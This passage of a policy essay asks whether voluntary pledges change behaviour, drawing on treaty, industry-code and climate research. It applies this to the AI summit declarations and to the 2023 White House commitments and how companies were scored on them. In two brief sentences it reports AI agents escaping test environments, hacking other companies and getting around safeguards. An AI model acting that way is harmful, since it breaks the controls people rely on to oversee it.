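This conflicts with Hathaway, whose few good results were for full democracies. One possible reason is that the two studies sorted countries differently. Hathaway used each country's democracy score in a given year, while Simmons grouped countries by how stable their regimes had been over time. Simmons also modelled the decision to ratify, to separate a government's reasons for joining from the effects of joining. That makes her estimates somewhat more believable, if she understood those reasons correctly.

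The Soviet Union was a stable autocracy when it signed the Helsinki Final Act, and its first ten years under the Act fit Simmons's theory well. Two of her three routes also apply to AI pledges. A declaration can put a subject on a ministry's agenda, and campaigners can organise around it. The third route, through the courts, requires a treaty with legal force inside a country, so an AI pledge could reach the courts only indirectly, for example through a negligence case.

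### Keeping easy promises

*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that a high rate of compliance without enforcement may only mean that governments chose undemanding terms. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were replying to international lawyers, who used to answer sceptics by pointing out that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. They define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States comply easily with shallow agreements because they have to change little. Deep agreements need enforcement because they give each state a reason to cheat.

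Ranking promises by compliance can place a less effective promise above a more effective one. If a government that would cut its emissions by 10% anyway promises 10% and delivers 10%, it has complied fully, but the promise has had no effect. If it instead promises 30% and delivers 20%, it has failed to comply but cut emissions by twice as much.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target. *The Ambition Trap* reports that the more ambitious a country's pledge is, the less likely the country is to implement it. Downs and his co-authors would expect this. An ambitious pledge that is only partly kept may still cut more emissions than a modest one kept in full, so the finding doesn't imply that countries should pledge less.

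It is hard to tell whether a treaty changes what countries do or attracts countries that would have complied anyway. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons found in 2000 that these countries imposed fewer restrictions than otherwise expected, and argued that markets punish governments that break the promise. Information about compliance with Article VIII is easy to get, which Hathaway contrasts with human rights. In 2005 Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence and argued that much of the apparent effect arose because the countries that accepted the article were already likely to comply. Researchers disagreed about whether the promise mattered, even with a binding rule, good data and over a hundred countries.

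The argument about depth applies to AI pledges with little adjustment. Judging a pledge's depth requires a guess at what the company would have done anyway, but not a large sample. By this measure, the 2023 red-teaming promise was shallow for the many companies that were already red-teaming their models.

### The chemical industry's code

The closest precedent for a pledge by AI companies is Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Later in the decade the industry's trade association adopted codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, and its members promised to follow them. In the period studied, the association did not require outside audits or penalise members that fell short.

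Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, so King and Lenox could compare members' plants with those of chemical companies outside the programme. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and that after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

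In my hypothetical example of the selection effect, the careful firms signed the pledge, but here the dirtier firms did, perhaps because they had more to gain from the badge. That could make the programme look worse than it was. However, a dirty plant can usually improve more cheaply than a clean one, so I would have expected members to improve faster even if the programme did nothing.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Every member benefits from the industry's good name but bears only part of the harm from damaging it, so each has a reason to join and then do little. This should be a smaller problem among AI developers. Six companies can monitor each other much more easily than the members of a whole trade association can. OpenAI is also far better known than a mid-sized solvent manufacturer, so a leading AI company would find it hard to break a pledge without being blamed individually.

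But outsiders know less about AI companies than King and Lenox knew about chemical plants. Members and non-members both had to report to the toxic release register, in the same format. There is no comparably detailed public register for AI safety work, for example one that lists the tests a company skipped before a release. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so it would be very difficult to do as good a study of AI.

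### Do voters punish a broken pledge?

Studies of treaties and industry codes measure what signatories did. Other studies test whether voters punish leaders who break promises, which would give leaders a reason to keep them. *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker, 2024) tested for these audience costs in American opinion about climate targets.

In one survey experiment, researchers asked 2,013 American adults to imagine the presidential election of 2028, three years after the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 65%. Each person chose between ten pairs of candidates, whose ages, professions, parties and policies varied at random. Candidates who rejected the pledge lost about six percentage points of expected vote share. Among the policies tested, only a tax cut limited to people with high incomes lost candidates more support, at 16 points. Positions on healthcare and immigration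 had smaller effects than rejecting the pledge.

Nearly all of this effect came from Democrats, among whom rejecting the pledge lowered a candidate's support by 13 points. Republicans slightly preferred candidates who rejected it. Party loyalty also weakened the effect. Democrats chose their own party's candidate over a Republican 67% of the time, and still did so 60% of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. The pledge mattered much more when Democrats chose between two Democrats. A president whose own supporters don't care about a pledge would therefore risk little by dropping it.

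The candidate descriptions also gave reasons: one candidate would cut emissions to meet the pledge and "avert the worst effects of climate change", and the other would miss the target to keep fossil fuel energy cheap. Voters may have been reacting to the climate policy rather than the broken promise. Casler and colleagues tried to separate these in a later experiment. Everyone read about a president with generally pro-climate policies, and some also read that the policies would probably help the country meet its climate goals. Those who read the extra information approved of the president more. I don't find this fully convincing, because telling people that a policy will help meet a target also tells them that it is fairly strong.

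They attribute this to targets making a complicated policy easy to judge, since a country is either on track or off it. They examined about 95,000 fifteen-second clips of television news about climate. Clips that mentioned Paris were ten percentage points more likely to use words such as "meet", "fail" and "target". They add that audience costs may weaken when a pledge is vague, as most AI declarations are.

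Casler and his co-authors argue that voters can react to a missed target without anyone telling them to be ashamed of it. In *What a Shame?* (2022), Tingley and Tomz test the more common hope that "naming and shaming" will make up for the lack of enforcement in the Paris Agreement. In their survey experiments, criticism from foreign countries increased Americans' support for complying. It worked best when the United States had kept part of its promise, and less well when it had done nothing or had complied fully. The government could also weaken the effect by defending its record. The two accounts are compatible, since voters might notice a missed target and then mind it more when an ally complains. Many governments and companies keep only part of their promises, which is when criticism worked best in the experiments, but they usually have a defence ready that could weaken its effect.

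Studies differ on whether other countries' behaviour affects public opinion. In another of their experiments, Casler and his co-authors found that Americans disapproved more of a missed pledge when similar countries were keeping theirs. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* surveyed about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States, and found that learning about other countries' behaviour did not change what kind of climate agreement people wanted. Both results can be right, because the first concerns approval of a leader and the second concerns the design of a treaty. People may want the same treaty whatever other countries do, and still be embarrassed when their own country fails to keep a pledge that others are keeping.

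*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* tests effects across borders with experiments in ten large emitters. A foreign government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. If AI is similar, a country shouldn't expect to win over its rivals' voters by offering to regulate its developers once those rivals do the same.

All of these studies measure opinion, which is much easier to change than behaviour. One economic experiment found that decentralized voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions (*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*). Survey participants also learn about the pledge from the survey itself, whereas few voters would notice a broken AI declaration, so I would treat the six-point effect as an upper limit for AI.

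### Pledges that reduce the demand for law

A company that makes a modest promise may be hoping to avoid a stricter law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether this works. Participants considered companies' voluntary environmental programmes and then gave their views on government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry took part.

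This is the best evidence we have for forestalling. The finding about activists and officials is the most worrying part, because we would expect them to recognise a weak company programme, even though voters may know little about it.

The result about full participation matters a lot for AI because a government can gather most of the leading American AI developers in one room, while signing up every company in an industry with hundreds of firms is hard. An AI pledge might therefore reduce the demand for law more than a typical environmental programme does. But participants in an experiment give their opinions shortly after reading about a programme. They don't spend two years watching companies miss deadlines or hear from lobbyists and campaigners trying to change their minds.

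Timing may explain why these results seem to contradict the Helsinki case, where a promise increased the pressure on the government that made it. A new promise is reassuring, and campaigners can use it against its sponsor only after the sponsor has broken it and someone has documented the breach. The group that documented breaches in Moscow formed about nine months after the signing. Hathaway similarly suggests that ratification might relieve pressure at first and give activists something to point to later. If this is right, a pledge is most likely to delay a law that legislators are considering just after companies sign.

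I know of no comparable experiment on AI pledges from 2025 or 2026, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell half of a sample of voters or legislators' staff about the Seoul commitments, then ask everyone whether they wanted binding rules. They could then tell some participants that a company had broken its commitment and see whether support for rules rose above its original level.

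Nobody could repeat the treaty studies for AI, because there are too few signatories. Suppose six companies sign a pledge, and researchers find six similar companies that didn't. A year later, five of the signatories use outside testers, compared with two of the others. If signing made no difference, and seven of the twelve companies were going to use outside testers anyway, a gap at least this large (50 percentage points) in the signatories' favour would appear by chance about 12% of the time. It would also be hard to find six similar companies that hadn't signed, since most leading American developers have signed something.

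## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and what their host governments did afterwards

There are too few signatories for a useful statistical analysis, so this section compares what each host government signed with what it did next. Britain offers the most material because it hosted the first summit, three years ago, and also announced an agreement on testing AI models that sounded much more like a promise than the declaration did.

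### Two texts from Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, mostly describes AI and its risks. Governments could carry out the plans it contains without passing a law or inspecting a model. Its agenda was for governments to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and for each to develop its own "risk-based policies", which could differ according to national circumstances and laws. The governments also resolved to support an international network of safety research and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

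The second text came out of a smaller meeting on the summit's last day. Ten of the countries and the EU, but not China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release, and said companies should not be left to "mark their own homework".

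The agreement contains much weaker commitments than the announcement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models, and planned to invest in their own testing capability, "depending on their circumstances". The agreement sets no deadline, does not define how much access testers should get, and does not require any company to hand over a model.

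Some of the governments attending were also cautious. In the British press release, Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### Did the companies give access?

Some companies seem to have made a more definite promise outside the published text. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported in *Safety first?* (2024) that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the AI Safety Institute access to their latest models ahead of release. Neither the companies nor the government published the wording at the time, so outsiders couldn't check whether it covered every model or what counted as access.

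Relying on press reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, that three of the four companies had failed to provide the requested access to their newest models. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an online post from the same month, found only one recent case in the public record of a company sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind had shared a model with the British institute, but the post described the sharing as minimal.

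The testers gave a more positive account. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, reported in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. These accounts are compatible, because engagement can include long talks about the terms of access. It is hard to say that the other three companies broke their word without knowing what they had promised, and a company could have honoured the published text by holding a few meetings with the testers.

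Access later improved, so the promise was partly kept. The AI Security Institute, in a post written before it took that name in February 2025, mentioned several pre-deployment tests and the start of joint testing with its American counterpart.

But the tests had limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute explained that testers usually sent prompts to a model through a programming interface and could not examine its training data. The company might also change the model between the test and the release, so the results might not apply to the version customers received. Testers had no legal power to delay the release if they found something alarming.

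The Ada Lovelace Institute used the companies' poor record to argue for a law that would let the government compel access and block unsafe models. The voluntary commitments could have backfired in this way, but only if the British government had legislated.

### Britain after its summit

The money for testing came before the summit, in April 2023, when the government announced a £100 million AI taskforce. The New Statesman noted that the first announcement focused less on safety than on "sovereign" AI capabilities that would help public services and economic growth. When Sunak later promoted the summit, he described the taskforce's work as safety research. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented as Britain's contribution to the testing plan.

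Sunak's Conservatives, who had created the AI Safety Institute, lost the election of July 2024. Labour kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cybercrime and would not work on bias. The Bletchley Declaration had listed bias mitigation among the subjects governments needed to address, so Britain dropped part of its own agenda, though it kept the part that had taken up most of the summit.

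Labour had promised British voters binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it was failing to keep that promise. In 2025 Computing's *IT Essentials* repeated a Guardian report in which a Labour source described the bill as "properly in the background". The delay did not violate the Bletchley Declaration, which asked for policies but let each government decide whether to include laws.

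By late 2025 Sunak, then out of office, was using the testing arrangement to argue against a law. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reports him saying in conversation that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the testers in London. This is weak evidence that the pledge stopped a law, since a former prime minister doesn't decide policy and his government had favoured light regulation before Bletchley as well. Still, a pledge would forestall a law through arguments of this kind, and Sunak had announced this pledge himself.

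### Seoul and Paris

The same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. The declaration added little that anyone could check, unlike the commitments that companies signed at Seoul.

Ministers from a larger group of countries set themselves one definite task at Seoul, which was to develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk, in time for discussion at the next summit. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and no government faced any visible consequences for leaving them out.

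South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, did pass a general law on AI in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. But Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the summit probably influenced the timing at most.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories to the Paris statement, including China, India and the African Union. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The American refusal was consistent with Vice President JD Vance's conduct at the summit, where, according to Computing, he lectured the other delegates about Europe's planned regulation of AI.

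Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is harder to interpret. The government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. If that was the real reason, Britain rejected the statement for being weaker than the Bletchley Declaration, which is hardly a retreat. Refusing alongside Washington also had obvious diplomatic benefits. Either way, the Bletchley Declaration did not require Britain to sign a later summit's statement.

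### New Delhi, and how many signed

The full text of the New Delhi Declaration, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration used "risk" or "risks" eighteen times. A short passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of better understanding "potential security aspects". Most of the rest concerns access to AI, skills, science and energy use.

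Reported numbers of signatories range from 86 to 92, mostly because people counted different things. When India released the text on 21 February, an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today gave the number as 86 countries, while the Indian ministry gave it as 88 countries and organisations. Both figures fit the same list, because two of the signatories are organisations: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

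Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days and that the ministry raised its total to 91. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave the total as 91 in the second half of March. The figure of 92 probably comes from wording like that in Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, which describes the United States as joining "91 countries and international organizations", even though the United States is already one of the 91.

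India had delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. On the original publication date, Michael Kratsios, the White House official leading the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he also advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects incumbent companies and shuts developing countries out. He welcomed the change in the summits' names, from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic.

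His government could sign the declaration without contradicting most of this, because it respects "national sovereignty" and describes nearly every scheme in it as voluntary. Its endorsers include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about depth suggests that a text with such broad support required hardly any of its endorsers to change what they were doing.

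Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion. She told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that American support showed the AI industry approved of the agenda. Earlier, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that she praised the testing commitments at Bletchley, where she was one of three civil society representatives at the table, but warned that a few companies were becoming too dominant.

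Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more favourable. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that they existed at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding law. Kak and Russell disagree more about what the declaration will lead to than about its text. Russell's hope depends on governments going further, but the declaration sets no date for them to do so and does not list what would count as progress.

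It is also hard to see how India could break its declaration. The text takes note of several shared platforms, such as a Trusted AI Commons that would collect tools and benchmarks, so the fairest test is whether anyone is using them in a year or two. Investment was a more tangible result. India expected more than $200 billion over the next two years, a figure that Fortune put in its headline beside the declaration. The government also set a Guinness World Record by collecting 250,946 individual pledges in 24 hours to use AI responsibly, though these pledges probably did not constrain anyone.

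### A more specific text, without the largest AI powers

Seven months after New Delhi, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) outside the summit series. The two-page text calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with qualified independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

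| | New Delhi Declaration | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launched | 21 February 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Mandatory, with independent evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Not mentioned | Governments share reports |
| International machinery | Voluntary platforms for tools, skills and research | A possible institution for standards and verification |
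| Support at launch | 86 countries and 2 organisations | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission |
| United States, China, Britain, France | All signed | None signed |

Twenty-two people signed the call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, though some press reports gave the number of countries as 22. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

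The leaders assembled this group quickly. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, got a yes from his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, within ten minutes. President Trump responded the day after the launch, telling the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI.

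The call is far more specific than the New Delhi text about what should happen, but less specific about what its signatories will do. They "call for" mandatory testing, but none promises to introduce it at home, although a prime minister is well placed to propose such a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds that would trigger a meeting.

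Reporter.gr notes that most of the countries pushing for global safeguards use advanced AI rather than build it. A government gives up little by demanding mandatory testing if the companies that would have to comply are in California. This is the selection effect again. The text attracted governments with little to lose from it, and it would have been a much deeper commitment for the countries that stayed away.

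Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected from the other direction. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws, including European legislation and the laws against computer attacks. On this view, a call for new institutions can delay enforcement even if its sponsors are sincere.

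Støre wanted to reach the absent governments through groups smaller and more focused than the United Nations. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* quotes his hope that the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject.

### Former hosts return to the subject

Two of the absent governments, France and Britain, had hosted earlier summits, and both returned to AI safety within weeks. On 9 November 2026 President Macron held a meeting, partly by video, with leaders from eight countries, the American treasury secretary and executives from seven companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the resulting Paris Call. Developers promised to tell the public about known risks, make it easier for independent experts to evaluate their models,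 and build ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments planned secure channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

Much of this repeats what Sunak announced in 2023. If companies had been giving outside testers the access they needed, there would have been little reason to request it in the Finnish-Norwegian call in September or the Paris Call in November. Wildeford's account of voluntary texts as a first step allows a more generous reading, that governments learned a general agreement to collaborate was not enough and asked for something firmer. The September text fits that reading well because it includes a demand for mandatory tests. The November text fits it less well, since Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué specified neither a timetable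 nor sanctions.

The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. In a year or so, outsiders will be able to check easily whether the repository contains the results for major models. None of the four summit declarations gave them such a simple way to check what governments had done.

Britain took part in the Paris meeting. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Støre had hoped. Three days later British and Norwegian ministers met and, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed to explore closer work on testing between the institute and its Norwegian counterpart. Britain moved closer to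 the sponsors of the September call but, as far as these accounts show, did not sign it.

### What lasted from the summits

The testing institutes have lasted longest. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the American institute obtained early access to new models from both companies that August. The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' international network has also dropped the word, and its new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The Paris Call gives the network a role in developing a common framework for evaluations.

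The International AI Safety Report has kept "safety" in its title. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in leading a review of the research on frontier risks. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, without the backing of the United States. The report has some independence, since it has continued after a major government withdrew its support. But a scientific report can continue without American support more easily than a testing body could, because it doesn't need access to unreleased models.

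The regular meeting has also survived, with the next one due in Geneva in 2027, but its subject has changed so much that it may be wrong to call this continuity. The Helsinki review meetings kept reviewing the same text, whereas each AI summit has produced a new one on the host's preferred themes. A government that had done nothing about the Bletchley agenda could sign a declaration about skills and energy efficiency in New Delhi in 2026.

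The shared position on frontier risk did not last. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, said that her country's institute would work "in lockstep" with Britain's. Little more than two years later, Kratsios told another summit in the same series that safety was the wrong subject. Nothing in the summit texts prevented the United States from changing its position when its government changed, or imposed consequences for doing so.

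### What the hosts would have done without a summit

Britain would probably have had a body that tested AI models even without the Bletchley Park summit, since it had already funded the taskforce and, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the companies had already promised access. But the summit may have influenced what that body became. The money was at first mainly an investment in British AI capability, and hosting the world's first AI safety summit gave the prime minister a strong reason to spend it on safety. If so, the preparations for the summit had much more effect than the wording of the declaration.

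The Bletchley summit more plausibly contributed to the spread of AI safety institutes. Britain's institute gave other governments a model to copy, and the joint meeting gave them a deadline for announcing something. But President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same week, so the United States might have created its institute anyway. Japan and Singapore are more likely to have copied Britain. At Bletchley, Singapore agreed to work directly with the British institute on tools for evaluating AI models, though this built on agreements the two countries had signed earlier that year.

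The report led by Bengio is the clearest product of a summit, because it needed many governments to agree at once on a chair and a mandate. Even without Bletchley, a substitute might have emerged, since the United Nations General Assembly has now confirmed the 40 members of its own scientific panel on AI. But governments might have waited two or three years longer for a shared assessment, which is a long time in this field.

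There is less sign of any effect in France and India. India wanted data centres and foreign investment before it hosted, and its declaration did not hinder either. Macron's meeting in November 2026 followed up talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color. The Finnish-Norwegian call cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real systems as its reasons for urgency, and it mentions none of the four summits. Incidents like these might have led to both texts even without the earlier declarations.

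When a government did decide to restrict a frontier model, it used a law. On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. Four months earlier, his government had signed the New Delhi Declaration, which promised wider access to AI.

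## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The governments at New Delhi promised very little that anyone could check. The commitments the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023 are more definite, because they name actions such as rewarding outsiders who report flaws in a model. Researchers have scored every company that signed them. The scores are fairly good evidence of which companies have published proof of keeping their promises, but much weaker evidence of whether the promises changed their behavior.

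### The promises and who made them

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the signatories' public record up to the end of 2024. The right-hand column of the table below shows how the signatories did on average.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
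| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own major new models to find weaknesses, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Share information about risks with governments and other companies, and set up or join a forum on safety standards | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders | 17% |
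| 4. Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety test results of significant new models | 64% |
| 7. Research on social risks | Support work on safety, bias, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
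| 8. Social benefit | Apply frontier AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI | 35% |

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. That September the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

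The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it and had almost no obligations for the models it sold. The September text covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it could also apply to a company like Cohere.

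The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies "intend" them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered the same issues, so a company could argue that a state or European law had already released it from part of its pledge.

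### How the researchers scored the companies

The commitments contain no test for whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and judged 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 judgements. They awarded a point if a company's own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

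Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. That is well above the roughly 50% agreement expected if both had awarded half the points at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and the companies could easily have read the same promises in different ways too.

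The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

Wang and colleagues gave some of these points by default. Half of the companies didn't make models that generate audio or images, and they got full credit for the commitment to mark such content, which is largely why that commitment has the highest average. Palantir got all three points for the security of model weights, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models. Without these 35 default points, the overall average falls only slightly, to about 50%.

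The paper also scores Palantir inconsistently. The headline figures for weight security, an average of 17% with eleven companies at zero, include a zero for Palantir. The detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Weight security is the worst result either way, and it matters because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

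### One promise, from its wording to its score

In the third commitment, each company promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" comparable to the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme is meant to catch, for example, an employee copying model weights for a competitor.

Wang and colleagues simplified this to whether the company runs an insider threat programme for its models or AI services. They gave Anthropic a 1 because its published safety policy refers to an insider risk programme. They gave OpenAI a 0 because they found nothing from it, and Amazon a 0 because they found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model. Nvidia and Salesforce both offer customers services for detecting insider threats, but they also got 0 because neither made clear that it used those services to protect its own AI.

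The question leaves out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because outsiders can't judge either. Anthropic's score of 1 therefore means only that it has described having a programme, which might be excellent or poor. OpenAI may well have a programme that it doesn't discuss, in which case the two companies differ only in what they publish.

### What the scores leave open

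Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score zero because it disclosed nothing, even if it acted. They note that companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. But they think most companies could say more without helping thieves, since at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

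But they seem too generous to the companies on red-teaming. In the first commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same public reports. Salesforce ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still scored 0, because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, social risks and national security. For a model within the scope of the pledge, failing to publish that information would break the promise however good the testing was. The low average for red-teaming is therefore stronger evidence of broken promises than the even lower average for weight security.

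Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't mean that a company's safeguards work. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies over the summer, and that the developers' own accounts showed their early-warning systems had failed.

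A more basic problem is that nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed. The researchers set their automated search to look for actions since the start of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, and they accepted some evidence that was even older. A 2019 document earned Salesforce its point for protecting children, and a 2022 list of prohibited uses earned Scale AI a point. Both companies signed in September 2023, so the pledge can't have led to either document. The researchers also didn't compare the signatories with companies that never signed.

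The results fit a selection effect. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned points on two indicators about sharing information with other companies, but the gap is still about 30 percentage points without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. The gap could also arise because the biggest developers have more staff to write safety reports, or because Forum members learn from one another.

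Signing early probably didn't itself raise a company's score. Six of the seven companies in the first round had joined the Forum by 2024, so the early signatories and the Forum members are nearly the same group. The exception, Inflection, signed in July 2023, never appeared among the Forum's members, and scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. One company isn't enough to be sure, but its score doesn't support the idea that early signatories took the pledge more seriously.

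The second commitment, on sharing information, is a good place to look for evidence that the commitments had an effect. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to set up or join a body for sharing information, and they founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. The promise may have prompted them to found it, or they may have already arranged to do so when they made the promise. Records of the negotiations would help to show which.

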